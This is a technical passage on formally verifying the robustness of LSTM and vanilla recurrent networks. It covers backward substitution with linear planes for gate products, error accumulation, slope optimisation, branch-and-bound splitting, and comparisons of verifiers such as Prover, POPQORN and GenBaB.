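A verifier chains together the bounds on individual gate products by backward substitution, from the class scores to the input frames. POPQORN and Prover do this, as does the recent DeepPrism, in which Lin and colleagues changed the planes but kept DeepPoly's substitution procedure.

### One LSTM step in reverse

Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on the score of the right class minus the score of one rival. The scores are affine in the last hidden state, so this difference is a weighted sum of hidden units plus a constant, and the weights are the right class's row of output weights minus the rival's. After one step back, the cell state has weights too. The general form is

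w·hₜ + m·cₜ + k

with m = 0 at the last time step. The rules below apply to each unit separately, with w and m standing for that unit's weights.

The verifier first replaces the output product σ(yᵒ)·tanh(cₜ) with a plane Aᵒyᵒ + Bᵒcₜ + Cᵒ. If w is positive or zero, it takes the lower plane. If w is negative, it takes the upper plane. The cell state now has the weight

n = m + w·Bᵒ

Next, the verifier writes out cₜ and replaces the forget and input products with planes, this time according to the sign of n:

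n·(Aᶠyᶠ + Bᶠcₜ₋₁ + Cᶠ) + n·(Aⁱyⁱ + Bⁱyᵍ + Cⁱ)

The slopes thus become weights on the four pre-activations: pᵒ = wAᵒ, pᶠ = nAᶠ, pⁱ = nAⁱ and pᵍ = nBⁱ. Each pre-activation is affine in the current frame and the previous hidden state, so inserting the definitions completes the step:

| Quantity | Weight after the step |
|---|---|
| Frame xₜ | Gₜ = pᵒWᵒ + pᶠWᶠ + pⁱWⁱ + pᵍWᵍ |
| Hidden state hₜ₋₁ | pᵒRᵒ + pᶠRᶠ + pⁱRⁱ + pᵍRᵍ |
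| Cell state cₜ₋₁ | n·Bᶠ, for each unit |
| Constant | k, plus w·Cᵒ + n·(Cᶠ + Cⁱ) for each unit, plus the p-weighted biases |

Apart from the finished term Gₜ·xₜ, the result has the same form as the starting expression but refers to the previous time step. The verifier repeats the procedure until it reaches the initial states, which are fixed numbers.

The weight n combines two routes to the cell state, one through hₜ and one through the forget product of step t + 1. The verifier should add their contributions before it chooses a plane. If the routes contribute 0.5 and −0.4, it then uses the lower planes with weight 0.1. Choosing a plane for each route separately would combine 0.5 times the lower planes with −0.4 times the upper ones. The resulting bound is still sound, but it is looser by 0.4 times the gap between the upper and lower planes.

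An upper bound reverses both sign rules. It needs its own pass, because different planes lead to different weights from the first replacement onwards.

Ko and colleagues derive the procedure for one step and give a formula for m steps. Their one-step constant already includes the output bias, but the m-step formula adds it separately, so code that uses the one-step constant in the m-step formula counts the bias twice.

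### Minimizing over the perturbation ball

At the end, only a linear function of the frames remains:

G₁·x₁ + … + Gₘ·xₘ + K

Let frame t be its original value x⁰ₜ plus a perturbation δₜ with ‖δₜ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality states that |Gₜ·δₜ| ≤ ‖Gₜ‖_q·‖δₜ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lower bound on the score difference is therefore

K + Σ Gₜ·x⁰ₜ − ε·Σ ‖Gₜ‖_q

Some perturbation in the ball always attains this value, so the Hölder step loses nothing. All the looseness comes from the planes.

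The same weights work for other threat models. If an attacker can change only frame 3, the verifier subtracts only ε‖G₃‖_q. If ε limits the norm of the perturbation to the whole sequence, the verifier concatenates all the Gₜ into one vector and subtracts ε times its q-norm. The planes stay sound as long as their boxes cover every input that the threat model allows.

### An example with one product

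Let v = x and z = 1 + 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that

σ(v)·tanh(z) − 0.3x > 0

It is true, since the expression has a minimum of 0.362, at x = 1. The variables fill box B from the earlier sections, with v in [−1, 1] and z in [0.5, 1.5]. The product has weight +1, so the verifier takes its lower bound. With the best lower plane, substitution gives

0.2906 + 0.12v + 0.1456(z − 1) − 0.3x

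= 0.2906 + 0.12x + 0.0728x − 0.3x

= 0.2906 − 0.1072x

The centre of the ball is 0 and its radius is 1, so the proven minimum is 0.2906 − 0.1072 = 0.183. The other bounds go through the same calculation:

| Lower bound on the product | After substitution | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.124 − 0.300x | −0.176 |
| Line in z | 0.184 − 0.240x | −0.057 |
| Line in v | 0.229 − 0.191x | 0.038 |
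| Plane | 0.291 − 0.107x | 0.183 |

The plane and the line in v prove the property, while the constant and the line in z fail. The term −0.3x is most harmful at x = 1, but the product is largest there, at 0.662. The constant bound uses 0.124 for the product at every x, although the product is that low only at x = −1. The proof therefore has to combine the smallest product with the most harmful value of −0.3x, even though the two never occur at the same x. A sloped bound cancels part of the −0.3x; the line in v cancels 0.109 of it and the plane 0.193.

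Constants would still certify a smaller ball, because shrinking the interval for x also shrinks the box. In this example, they prove the property up to a radius of about 0.66.

The plane helps only if the verifier substitutes it before minimizing. If the verifier first computed the plane's lowest value over the box, 0.098, and then subtracted 0.3, it would get −0.202. This is a worse bound than the constant gives, because the plane falls below the product's true range at the corner (−1, 0.5).

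Even with substitution, the plane's result is 0.178 below the true minimum, because the worst input produces the corner (1, 1.5), where the plane is that far below the surface. The plane touches the surface at the corners (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1.5), but no x produces either of them, since the pair (v, z) moves along the other diagonal as x varies.

### Which paths survive

In an LSTM, the slopes of the bounds on each gate product determine which earlier quantities can still cancel against each other. A constant bound has slope zero in both variables, so it no longer depends on earlier quantities through that product. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves the extreme case for feedforward networks, in which every activation has constant bounds. All the weights then become zero the first time activations are replaced by their bounds,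 and the result is the same as that of interval arithmetic.

The same happens in an LSTM if the output products of the last step have constant bounds. The earlier planes then affect the result only through the intervals they helped to compute. A constant bound on one saturated unit does much less harm because it removes only the dependencies that pass through that unit.

A line keeps only one of a product's two variables, so the bound can be carried back only through that variable. On the forget product, a line in the cell state passes the weight n·Bᶠ to cₜ₋₁ but drops the forget gate. A line in the gate drops cₜ₋₁ and keeps the gate, so the proof can reach older steps only through hₜ₋₁. On the output product, a line in the gate cuts the link to cₜ and therefore to all the forget and input products behind that unit. A plane can keep both paths, though for some boxes one of its best slopes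 is zero or close to it.

### How a loose interval spreads

If an earlier step gave intervals that are too wide, the planes at later steps must cover values that no input produces.

Suppose the network and input in the example stay the same, with x still between −1 and 1, but the verifier computes intervals that are 20 percent too wide, putting v in [−1.2, 1.2] and z in [0.4, 1.6]. The constant then gives −0.212 instead of −0.176. The line in v gives −0.025 instead of 0.038, so its proof fails. A best plane for the wider box, with the same slope of 0.12 in v, still gives 0.160.

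The corner limit on the planes' mean gap is a product of two ranges, so it grows more than proportionally as the intervals widen. Here, widening both intervals by 20 percent raises the limit by 42 percent, from 0.102 to 0.145.

In an LSTM, the extra width feeds back into the next time step. The hidden state enters all four pre-activations there, so its wider bounds enlarge the boxes of all three gate products, and the recurrent weights can amplify the error along the way. The feedback loop is shorter in a vanilla network, but Lin and Hong describe the same accumulation of relaxation errors through the recurrent connections.

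The cell state has a second way of carrying error forward, and this one needs no recurrent weights. If the forget gate has the value f, an error E in cₜ₋₁ becomes an error f·E in cₜ, and the two new relaxations add their own error η:

Eₜ = f·Eₜ₋₁ + η

A gate retains error for as long as it retains information, so more error accumulates when f is larger. With η = 0.01, the error after 14 steps is 0.02 for f = 0.5, 0.077 for f = 0.9 and 0.14 for f = 1.

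This calculation is optimistic because it treats η as fixed. By the corner limit, the error of the forget product grows with the width of the cell state's interval. If the gate varies between 0.8 and 0.9, the mean gap is at least 0.05 when the interval has width 1 and at least 0.2 when it has width 4. The product adds no new error only if the gate is constant, because the product is then linear.

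Hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, so a verifier can clip their intervals to that range. The cell state has no fixed limit: starting from zero, its magnitude can grow by almost 1 per step, so the only general guarantee is |cₜ| ≤ t. A wide interval for the cell state can be harmless, because the output product uses tanh(cₜ). If the interval is [3, 14], tanh stays between 0.995 and 1. If it is [−3, 14], tanh covers nearly its whole range, and the bounds on the output product become very loose.

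Ryou and colleagues say Prover certifies fewer images as the number of frames grows because error accumulates. The error also depends on which frames can change. If the first frame can change, the verifier has to relax every step, but if only the last frame can change, all earlier states are fixed numbers and need no relaxation.

### What the intervals cost

The final check takes little compute. With ten classes and 14 time steps, the verifier carries nine score differences back through 14 steps each, which makes 126 single-step substitutions. Ryou and colleagues also certify a speech classifier with 35 words, which needs 34 differences.

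Most of the computation goes into finding the boxes. Each LSTM unit has five intervals per time step, four for the pre-activations and one for the new cell state. The tightest result requires a separate backward pass to the start of the sequence for each end of each interval. Passes from later time steps are longer, so the total length grows with the square of the number of steps. With 32 units, 4 steps require about 2,200 single-step substitutions and 14 steps about 30,000. The verifier can do many of these in parallel as matrix multiplications, but it must process the time steps in order.

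Measured times grow more slowly than these counts. Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours for 4 frames and a day for 14, so 3.5 times as many frames took six times as long. With 32 hidden units, Prover's variant with adjustable planes took 14.5 seconds for 4 frames and 32.1 seconds for 7. Neither comparison isolates the backward passes, because the times also include fitting the planes, and the fitting time grows only in proportion to the number of frames.

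A verifier can save time by stopping each backward pass early. As it works forward, it stores lower and upper bounds on every quantity as linear functions of the input. A later pass can go back a fixed number of steps and substitute the stored functions. For a feedforward network with m layers, *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* gives the amount of computation as proportional to m² for full passes, r·m for passes that stop after r layers, and m for one-layer passes, which amount to a purely forward method.

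Stopping early loosens the bounds for the same reason that choosing planes before adding up the weights does. The stored functions enter the calculation separately, so contributions that would have cancelled further back no longer do. The supplement contains a proof that, with the same bounding lines, a full final pass is at least as tight as the forward method. The proof assumes that the lines have non-negative slopes, but planes for gate products can violate this because σ(v)·z falls as v rises when z is negative. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to an LSTM.

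A backward pass works with any valid intervals, so a verifier can mix methods. One option is to compute all the intervals with the forward method and run full backward passes only for the class scores. In the supplement's test on a normally trained image classifier with ReLU activations, this scheme and the forward method both gave output ranges 10 to 1,000 times narrower than the corresponding methods based on interval arithmetic. Full backward passes for every layer did not fit into 12 GB of GPU memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. For a long sequence, it is reasonable to start with intervals that are quick to compute and tighten only those that turn out to matter.

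### Finding the step that spoiled a certificate

Comparing the certified radii of single frames can't by itself show where the bounds become loose, because a small radius can come from either a sensitive network or a loose proof. Ryou and colleagues found smaller radii for early frames and attributed them to approximation error, which has more steps to pass through. Ko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in handwriting and attributed it to the task, since an early pen movement shifts everything drawn after it. Both explanations may be right.

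The failed backward pass contains better evidence. Its final linear function has a known worst input x*, the one that attains the Hölder bound. Running the network on x* gives the true value of every gate product there. Each replacement in the pass changed the result by the product's weight times the distance between the product and its plane, and all the other operations were exact. Therefore

true score difference at x* − proven bound = sum of |weight| × |product − plane|

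where the weight is w for an output product and n for a forget or input product, and the sum runs over all units and time steps. Adding the terms for each step shows how much of the looseness arose there. This requires one run of the network, plus the weights and planes that the verifier already has. In the example with one product, the sum has a single term, 0.662 − 0.483, which accounts for the difference between 0.362 and 0.183 apart from rounding.

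The same run provides two checks. First, if the true score difference at x* is negative, x* is an adversarial example, and certification cannot succeed even with tighter bounds. Second, in a pass for a lower bound, weight × (product − plane) should never be negative, because each plane should lie on the correct side of the product. A negative value beyond rounding error means that a plane is unsound, that the verifier chose the wrong plane, or that an interval is too narrow.

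The largest loss at one step may be caused by an earlier step. For example, a plane at step 9 may be loose only because step 3 produced a wide interval. To find the cause, one can run the network on many inputs from the ball, including x*, and record the range of each pre-activation and cell state. Dividing the width of the proven interval by the width of the observed range gives a ratio for each step, and a sudden rise in this ratio suggests where the looseness began. Sampling misses extreme values, so the ratio exaggerates the looseness somewhat.

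A more direct test is to shrink the intervals of a single step to the observed ranges, then recompute the later intervals and the final bound. If the bound rises sharply, that step is worth tightening. The recomputed bound is not a certificate, because the observed ranges are not proven limits. The verifier still has to tighten the step's intervals by a sound method, such as a full backward pass where it previously stopped early. The old planes remain sound on the smaller box, so the verifier can keep any whose refitted replacement gives a worse final bound.

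Lin and Hong automate a related search for vanilla networks. They rank the neurons whose intervals straddle zero by SHAP attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron's value contributes to the correct class's score. They keep a fixed share of the highest-ranked neurons and process them in time order, because tightening an early interval also tightens the later ones. After each change they recompute only the steps that follow. Because the attribution measures a neuron's influence and not how loose its bounds are, a neuron with a large influence and a narrow interval can rank first while contributing little to the failure. The loss at x* is therefore a useful second criterion.

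## Choosing the bounds to suit the property being proved

As the example with two sigmoids showed, a certificate depends on the bounds at the worst input, not on the mean gap. For gate products too, the planes with the smallest mean gap can be far from the surface at the point that determines whether the proof succeeds.

### A looser line that proves more

Suppose a network has two inputs, v and z, which each range over [−1, 1] and so fill box A. The property to prove is

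σ(v)·tanh(z) + 0.18v + 0.5 > 0

The expression has its minimum, 0.115, at v = −1, z = −1, where the product is −0.205. The table compares four lower bounds from the earlier sections. The mean gap is the mean difference between each lower bound and its matching upper bound.

| Lower bound on the product | Mean gap | Value at (−1, −1) | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.11 | −0.557 | −0.237 |
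| Line in z | 0.36 | −0.563 | −0.243 |
| Best plane | 0.35 | −0.317 | 0.003 |
| Line in v | 0.77 | −0.205 | 0.115 |

The line in v has more than twice the mean gap of the line in z, but it proves the property and the line in z does not. At v = 1, z = 1, the line in v is 1.12 too low. This error doesn't loosen the final bound, because the final minimum is at the opposite corner, where the line is exact.

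The ranking of the bounds depends on the property being proved. If −0.18v replaces +0.18v, the worst corner moves to v = 1, z = −1. The plane and the constant are exact there, and both lines are slightly too low. A verifier that fits its bounds before computing the weights in the backward pass can't determine which of these cases applies.

### When a tighter bound is safe to prefer

One lower bound dominates another if it is at least as high everywhere on the box. On box A the best plane dominates the constant, but neither the plane nor the line in v dominates the other, because they cross.

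Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) report in *Fastened CROWN* that a dominating bound sometimes gives a worse result. This happens because backward substitution uses the interval to choose the lines but doesn't then restrict z to it. Suppose the verifier has the interval [0, 1] for z and needs a lower bound on tanh(z). The chord 0.762z dominates the constant 0 on this interval. But if the linear bound on z in terms of the input goes down to −0.5, substitution gives −0.381 with the chord and 0 with the constant. The linear bound can be looser than the interval when the interval comes from a different method, for example after the verifier has intersected it with the result of the corner rule.

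Fixing the intervals is therefore not enough to guarantee that a dominating bound helps. Lyu and colleagues prove the guarantee for feedforward networks when the verifier uses the same set of lines for every neuron it bounds, including when it computes the intervals. They call this condition self-consistency. Backward substitution then finds the exact minimum of a linear program whose constraints are the bounding lines. Tighter lines shrink the set of points that satisfy the constraints, so the minimum can't decrease.

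*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* states a version of the guarantee for intervals from any sound method, provided that the looser lines, when substituted back, never give a pre-activation a wider range than its interval. It refers to Lyu and colleagues for the proof. It proves the guarantee itself only for the forward method, as described earlier, and with the lines in earlier layers unchanged. Both papers deal with lines in one variable, so neither covers gate products directly.

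The argument extends to planes. If every pair (v, z) stays inside its box in all the combinations of inputs and internal values that the looser planes allow, the tighter planes allow only a subset of those combinations. Backward substitution finds the minimum over each set, so the tighter planes give a bound at least as good. The pairs stay inside their boxes if the verifier computed every box with full backward passes that used the looser planes.

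Lyu and colleagues also prove, without that condition, that raising a lower line or lowering an upper line never loosens the result if the slopes stay fixed. The same holds for planes, because changing the constant term leaves every weight in the backward pass unchanged. A verifier should therefore shift a plane outward only as far as soundness and rounding require.

Good candidate bounds usually touch the surface at different points and cross in between, so one seldom dominates another. The verifier has to use the property being proved to choose between them.

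### Mixing candidate planes in Prover

Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, fits several planes and then searches for the mixture that proves the highest lower bound on the quantity being certified. In the one-product example from the previous section, v = x and z = 1 + 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1, and the property is σ(v)·tanh(z) − 0.3x > 0. The true minimum of the left side is 0.362, and the plane with the smallest mean gap proves a lower bound of 0.183.

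For each lower and each upper bound, Prover fits one plane to sample points from the whole box. It then cuts the box into two triangles along one diagonal and into two more along the other, and fits a plane to samples from each triangle. The exact shift makes all five planes sound on the whole box. In the example, one triangle has its corners at (1, 0.5), (1, 1.5) and (−1, 1.5). With enough samples, fitting there gives approximately the plane

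0.2857 + 0.214v + 0.324(z − 1)

This plane is slightly lower than the original at the centre of the box, but much closer to the surface near (1, 1.5). After substitution it becomes 0.2857 + 0.076x, which gives a proven minimum of 0.210. The original plane becomes 0.2906 − 0.1072x. The two slopes have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when the planes are averaged. A weighted average of 41 percent of the original plane and 59 percent of the new one gives a proven minimum of 0.287, well above the minimum from either plane alone.

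Prover finds such weights by gradient descent. It starts with five random numbers per bound and uses the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1. It then runs the backward pass with the mixed planes and computes how the lower bound on the score difference changes with each number. It adjusts the numbers to raise this lower bound and repeats the pass and adjustment up to 100 times, stopping early if the lower bound becomes positive. Prover runs a separate search for each rival class and certifies the input only if every search succeeds.

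Every mixture is sound, because a weighted average of sound lower planes never rises above the highest of them. A badly chosen step can loosen the bound but can't produce a false certificate. The search can only reach weighted averages of the five candidate planes.

The amount of computation depends on the number of gates and classes. For the LSTM with 32 units and 14 frames, Prover adjusts up to 13,440 weights. With ten classes, the search can take up to 900 gradient steps, each requiring a backward pass and its derivatives. Prover doesn't refit the candidates during the search.

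In Ryou and colleagues' example of a two-unit LSTM cell, the planes with the smallest gap give a lower bound of −0.11, and mixing raises it to 0.01. These figures illustrate the method but don't prove the property, because both distinct candidate planes printed for the last product are unsound on the printed box.

### Optimizing the slopes themselves

A verifier can also adjust the slopes directly instead of mixing fixed candidates. α-CROWN does this for ReLU. When the input interval straddles zero, the line αx is a sound lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. At each step, α-CROWN changes each α in the direction that improves the final bound, then clips it to that range.

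A sigmoid needs a different intercept for every slope. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, calculate the intercept from the two points where the sigmoid has that slope. SLiR also uses these points. The upper line is the tangent at the positive point, and the lower line is the tangent at the negative one. Their method, α-sig, calculates in advance which slopes give a sound line on the neuron's interval, and clips each slope to that range after each step. It also checks the sign of the weight in front of each sigmoid at every step, because changing a slope in one layer can flip the sign of a weight in an earlier layer, and the verifier then needs the other bound.

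Kern and colleagues use their shifted lines in a similar loop, adjusting each slope according to the derivative of the final bound. Instead of clipping, they write the slope as

a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ)

where a_min and a_max are the limits from the convex hull and θ can be any number. The optimizer changes θ, so the slope always stays within the useful range. Because better slopes also tighten the intervals, the program recalculates the limits at every step. In a test on an image classifier, optimizing the slopes without these limits made the bounds much worse after the first step.

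The table shows their results on two networks with six layers of 500 neurons each. They tried to certify 100 MNIST images at an l∞ radius of 8/255, skipping any that the network already misclassified. The SLiR rows use the exact formulas for sigmoid and tanh.

| Method | Network | Certified at the start | Certified after optimization | Time at the start | Time with optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
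| α-CROWN | Sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 16 s | 3,185 s |
| SLiR | Sigmoid | 29 | 33 | 205 s | 4,966 s |
| α-CROWN | Tanh | 10 | 20 | 19 s | 3,579 s |
| SLiR | Tanh | 16 | 21 | 201 s | 4,953 s |

SLiR starts with better lines, but the two methods' final results differ by at most one image. For these two functions, optimizing the slopes seems to matter more than how the program represents them. Optimization also makes α-CROWN take nearly 200 times as long.

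In 2019, Lyu and colleagues optimized the tangent points of sigmoid and tanh lines. They let the backward pass for each neuron use its own set of lines, giving up self-consistency to get tighter bounds. The results are still sound because every line used is sound. For sigmoid networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained to diagnose faults in electric drives, the average certified radius rose by 39 percent with four layers, 89 percent with eight and 93 percent with twelve. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gain under the l∞ norm grew from 18 percent with four layers to 38 percent with eight. Recurrent networks might also benefit, since every time step adds depth, but these experiments used only feedforward networks.

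Loose intervals can outweigh the benefit of good slopes. Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on randomly generated four-layer networks, but computed α-sig's intervals with plain interval arithmetic. In their first experiment, α-sig's bounds were between 0.03 and 1.06 percent better on networks with 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer. On the smallest networks they were up to 32 percent worse, which Chevalier and colleagues attribute to the looser intervals. α-sig was about 8 times faster on the largest networks and 360 times faster on the smallest.

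The same kind of loop can also be used for a gate product, with two slopes per plane and a constant calculated from Prover's list of candidate points. General libraries that treat the multiplication separately can instead optimize the weights they use to average the McCormick planes.

In the one-product example, optimizing both slopes leads to the plane

0.2906 + 0.1736v + 0.2528(z − 1)

After substitution, the new plane's slopes contribute 0.3x, which exactly cancels the −0.3x in the property. The proven minimum is 0.291, compared with 0.183 for the original plane, although the two planes have the same mean gap.

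Every step stays sound, however poor the slopes are, if the verifier recalculates the constant whenever the slopes change. It can therefore stop at any time and keep the best bound so far, provided it has also proved the intervals that bound relies on. It may not find the best slopes, because the problem is generally non-convex in deeper networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In the example, no plane can give a bound above 0.291. At x = 0, the pair (v, z) is at the centre of the box and the term −0.3x is zero, so the final bound can't exceed the plane's height at the centre. The values at opposite corners limit this height to 0.291.

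Using several planes at once, or a curved convex relaxation, doesn't help. A convex relaxation of the product contains the product's surface and every straight segment between two points on it. The surface has height 0.338 at (1, 0.5) and 0.243 at (−1, 1.5), so any convex relaxation over this box must include their midpoint, which has height 0.291 at the centre of the box. The actual product there is 0.381.

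Chevalier and colleagues cite Salman and colleagues for a general form of this limit, called the convex relaxation barrier. Even tight relaxations of a network's activation functions are sometimes too weak to settle whether a property holds. The example shows that gate products face such a limit too. It comes from two corners of the box that no input can reach, because z is always 1 + 0.5v. A relaxation that kept this relation could exclude those corners, but one that bounds the product using only its box can't.

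### Splitting intervals in GenBaB

A verifier can get past this limit by dividing the problem into cases. GenBaB, the framework in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, first tries to prove the property without splitting. If that fails, it chooses a neuron with interval [l, u] and splits the interval at a branching point p, creating one case for [l, p] and one for [p, u]. It relaxes the affected functions again on the smaller intervals and computes a new final bound for each case. Cases with a positive bound are proved, and GenBaB splits the others further until none remain or time runs out.

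With splitting, even constants can prove the property in the example. Without it, they give a lower bound of −0.176. Splitting at v = 0 proves the property on the left half, because the product is at least 0.124 and −0.3x is not negative there. On the right half, the lower constant rises to 0.231, which is still too low to offset −0.3 at x = 1. Splitting that half at 0.5 and its upper part at 0.75 completes the proof. The lowest proven minimum among the four cases is 0.014, for v between 0.75 and 1.

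This calculation keeps z in [0.5, 1.5]. If the verifier also recalculates the interval for z after the first split, z is at least 1 on the right half, the constant rises to 0.381, and no further split is necessary. Suitable planes, used instead of constants, prove a bound of about 0.35 with the same single split, compared with the 0.291 limit for the undivided box. GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it splits, which makes each case faster to compute but may require more cases. It passes the restriction to the backward pass using Lagrange multipliers, which are extra adjustable numbers that let the final bound account for which side of p the neuron is on.

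Splitting an interval away from its midpoint can give tighter bounds. Before verifying any inputs, GenBaB takes many possible pairs of endpoints and finds, for each pair, the branching point that minimizes the total area between the bounds on the two sides, or the volume for a multiplication. When a neuron feeds several functions, as an LSTM's cell state feeds both a tanh and the next forget product, GenBaB adds together the gaps between their bounds. It stores the results in a table and later uses the entry for the closest pair of endpoints, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Each model needs only one table, which took 49 seconds to build for a sigmoid network and 761 seconds for an LSTM.

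To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. It updates only the relaxations of the functions that the neuron feeds directly, then uses linear bounds stored during the first attempt to extend the calculation directly to the network's input. An older rule, designed for ReLU networks, stops the calculation early and drops the remaining linear terms.

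The choice of neuron mattered much more than the branching point in tests on CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons. For each network, the tests used 100 images on which plain CROWN had failed but an attack had found no adversarial example.

| Images certified | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized lines, no splitting | 28 | 25 |
| Splitting with the older rule, at midpoints | 34 | 34 |
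| Splitting with GenBaB's rule, at midpoints | 57 | 48 |
| GenBaB's rule and branching points from the table | 58 | 49 |

The two parts of a split interval cover the whole interval, so every input in the ball belongs to at least one case. A bound for one case proves the property only for the inputs in that case, so GenBaB certifies the property only when every case has passed. Poor estimates or table entries can waste time, but they don't affect soundness, because GenBaB computes a valid bound for each case after splitting.

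Each further interval that GenBaB splits can double the number of cases, and the tests allowed 300 seconds per image. That may be too little time to make progress if the initial bounds are very loose. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, GenBaB certified 62 images both with and without splitting. Its designers suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose, possibly because the network had no robustness training.

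## What the experiments show

POPQORN provides the most direct test of planes, lines and constants. Ko and colleagues ran their LSTM verifier with each kind of bound, changing only how it treated the gate products. Their main text gives no figures from this comparison and refers readers to the supplement. The other published experiments provide indirect evidence, and most of them changed more than the gate bound.

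### Constants in place of lines, before the LSTM

One experiment by Ryou and colleagues compared constants with lines without changing the rest of their verifier, Prover. It used speech classifiers, which convert a recording into frequency features before passing them to the LSTM. This preprocessing involves squares and logarithms, both of which Prover normally bounds with lines.

The classifier recognizes ten spoken digits from the Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD). It has two LSTM layers of 32 units, receives 14.7 frames per recording on average and is 83.6 percent accurate. Perturbations are measured in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording, so −80 dB allows each sample to change by up to one ten-thousandth of that peak.

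| Share of recordings certified | −90 dB | −80 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Lines for square and logarithm | 86% | 70% |
| Constants for square and logarithm | 61% | 20% |

Constants hurt certification much more at the larger perturbation, where the intervals are wider. But the result probably overstates how much they would hurt on a typical gate product, because constants on every logarithm cut all links between the LSTM and the original signal. Constants on a few saturated gates would leave most of those links in place.

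### Certified radii and successful attacks

Ko and colleagues measured certified radii on MNIST images cut into 4, 7 or 14 frames, with every frame allowed to change. They compared these radii with two other distances. One is CLEVER-RNN, which uses the steepest gradients found near the input to estimate the safe distance, without a guarantee. The other is the distance at which adversarial examples were found by an adapted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that searches for them by optimization. The table gives average l∞ distances for networks with 32 units.

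| Network | Frames | Certified | Estimated | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |
| Vanilla | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Vanilla | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Vanilla | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 35 |

The true safe distance lies between the certified radius and the attack distance, so the ratio in the last column is the product of two unknown factors: how far the certified radius falls below the true distance and how far the attack distance exceeds it. The ratio therefore does not measure how loose the bounds are. If the true distance for the 14-frame LSTM were 0.10, the certified radius would be too low by a factor of 10 and the attack distance too high by a factor of 3. Ko and colleagues also tuned the attack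 to give more weight to finding any adversarial example, and reduced its size only afterwards.

When the number of frames rises from 4 to 14, the LSTM's certified radius halves while its attack distance rises by 24 percent. The true minimum distance can't both fall and rise, so the bounds get looser, the attack gets weaker, or both. If the CLEVER-RNN estimates are right, looser bounds explain most of the change, because the estimate grows from 3.8 to 12 times the certified radius while the attack distance stays at about three times the estimate. But the estimates are sometimes wrong. For a 14-frame vanilla network with 64 units, the average l1 estimate is 2.60 and the average attack distance is 2.11, so on some inputs the estimate must exceed a distance at which an attack succeeded.

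The vanilla networks contain no gate products, yet their ratios are as large as those of the LSTMs and their certified radii are slightly smaller. This shows that a verifier's bounds can become just as loose over 14 steps when each step needs only lines around tanh. It does not prove that gate products are harmless, because the networks have different weights.

Width had little effect. At 4 frames, the LSTM's certified radius was 0.0202 with 32 units and 0.0218 with 128.

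Each l2 figure is the radius of a ball around a single frame, so the figures need converting before they can be compared across sequence lengths. Multiplying by the square root of the number of frames gives the distance the whole image can move. For the LSTM with 32 units, the per-frame radius falls about fourfold, from 0.2321 at 4 frames to 0.0593 at 14, but the whole-image distance falls only about twofold, from √4 × 0.2321 = 0.46 to √14 × 0.0593 = 0.22. The l∞ figures, which need no conversion, also fall about twofold.

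### What Cert-RNN's figures compare

Du and colleagues report that Cert-RNN's certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's on RNN-2-32, a vanilla network that classified handwritten digits given as pen strokes. Vanilla networks have no gate products, so this result doesn't show how well planes bound them.

Something else must be the cause. The lines around tanh are not an obvious candidate, because Cert-RNN's parallel lines are usually no tighter than CROWN's separate lines. The final check may be part of the explanation, because POPQORN's published formulas bound each class score separately, while a zonotope lets the verifier bound the difference between two scores directly.

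On the LSTM model LSTM-1-32, POPQORN took 46.78 minutes on average and Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes, which makes Cert-RNN about 18 times faster. Elsewhere, Du and colleagues state that it is 23 times faster on the same model and dataset, which does not match these averages. They might have averaged the ratios for individual inputs instead.

The two methods differ in how they represent sets of values, how they relax each function, and whether they search for planes numerically or compute them from formulas. The last difference makes the speed-up believable, but the running times are weak evidence of which planes are tighter.

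### Prover against POPQORN

Ryou and colleagues made a closer comparison, between their own verifier and POPQORN. Both bound gate products with planes and substitute backwards, and both were run on the same LSTM, which has one layer of 32 units, reads each MNIST image as 7 frames and is 96.5 percent accurate. For each frame, each verifier searched for the largest l∞ change it could certify when only that frame was changed. Because POPQORN was slow, the test used only ten images.

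Prover certified larger radii at every frame, whether it used fixed planes or mixed candidate planes to suit each input. The times below are for changes to the first frame, which pass through all seven steps.

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Prover, fixed planes | 65 s |
| Prover, mixed planes | 348 s |
| POPQORN | 2,160 s |

The result with fixed planes supports the view that POPQORN's descent often stops at poor planes, because the two methods use nearly the same criterion for a good plane and differ mainly in how they find one. Some of Prover's advantage may again come from the final check, where it bounds the difference between two scores directly. POPQORN did not do this if its code followed its published formulas.

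Certified radii from different networks can't rank verifiers. Comparing the two papers' main results would make POPQORN look stronger than Prover, the opposite of what this head-to-head test found. On its own 7-frame LSTM with 32 units, POPQORN certified radii with an average of 0.0165 and a standard deviation of 0.0044. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution, at least 68 percent of those radii were above 0.01. On a network of the same size, with all frames allowed to change by 0.01, Prover certified only 56 percent of images with fixed planes and 63 percent with mixed planes. However, the two networks have different trained weights, and their pixels may also be scaled differently.

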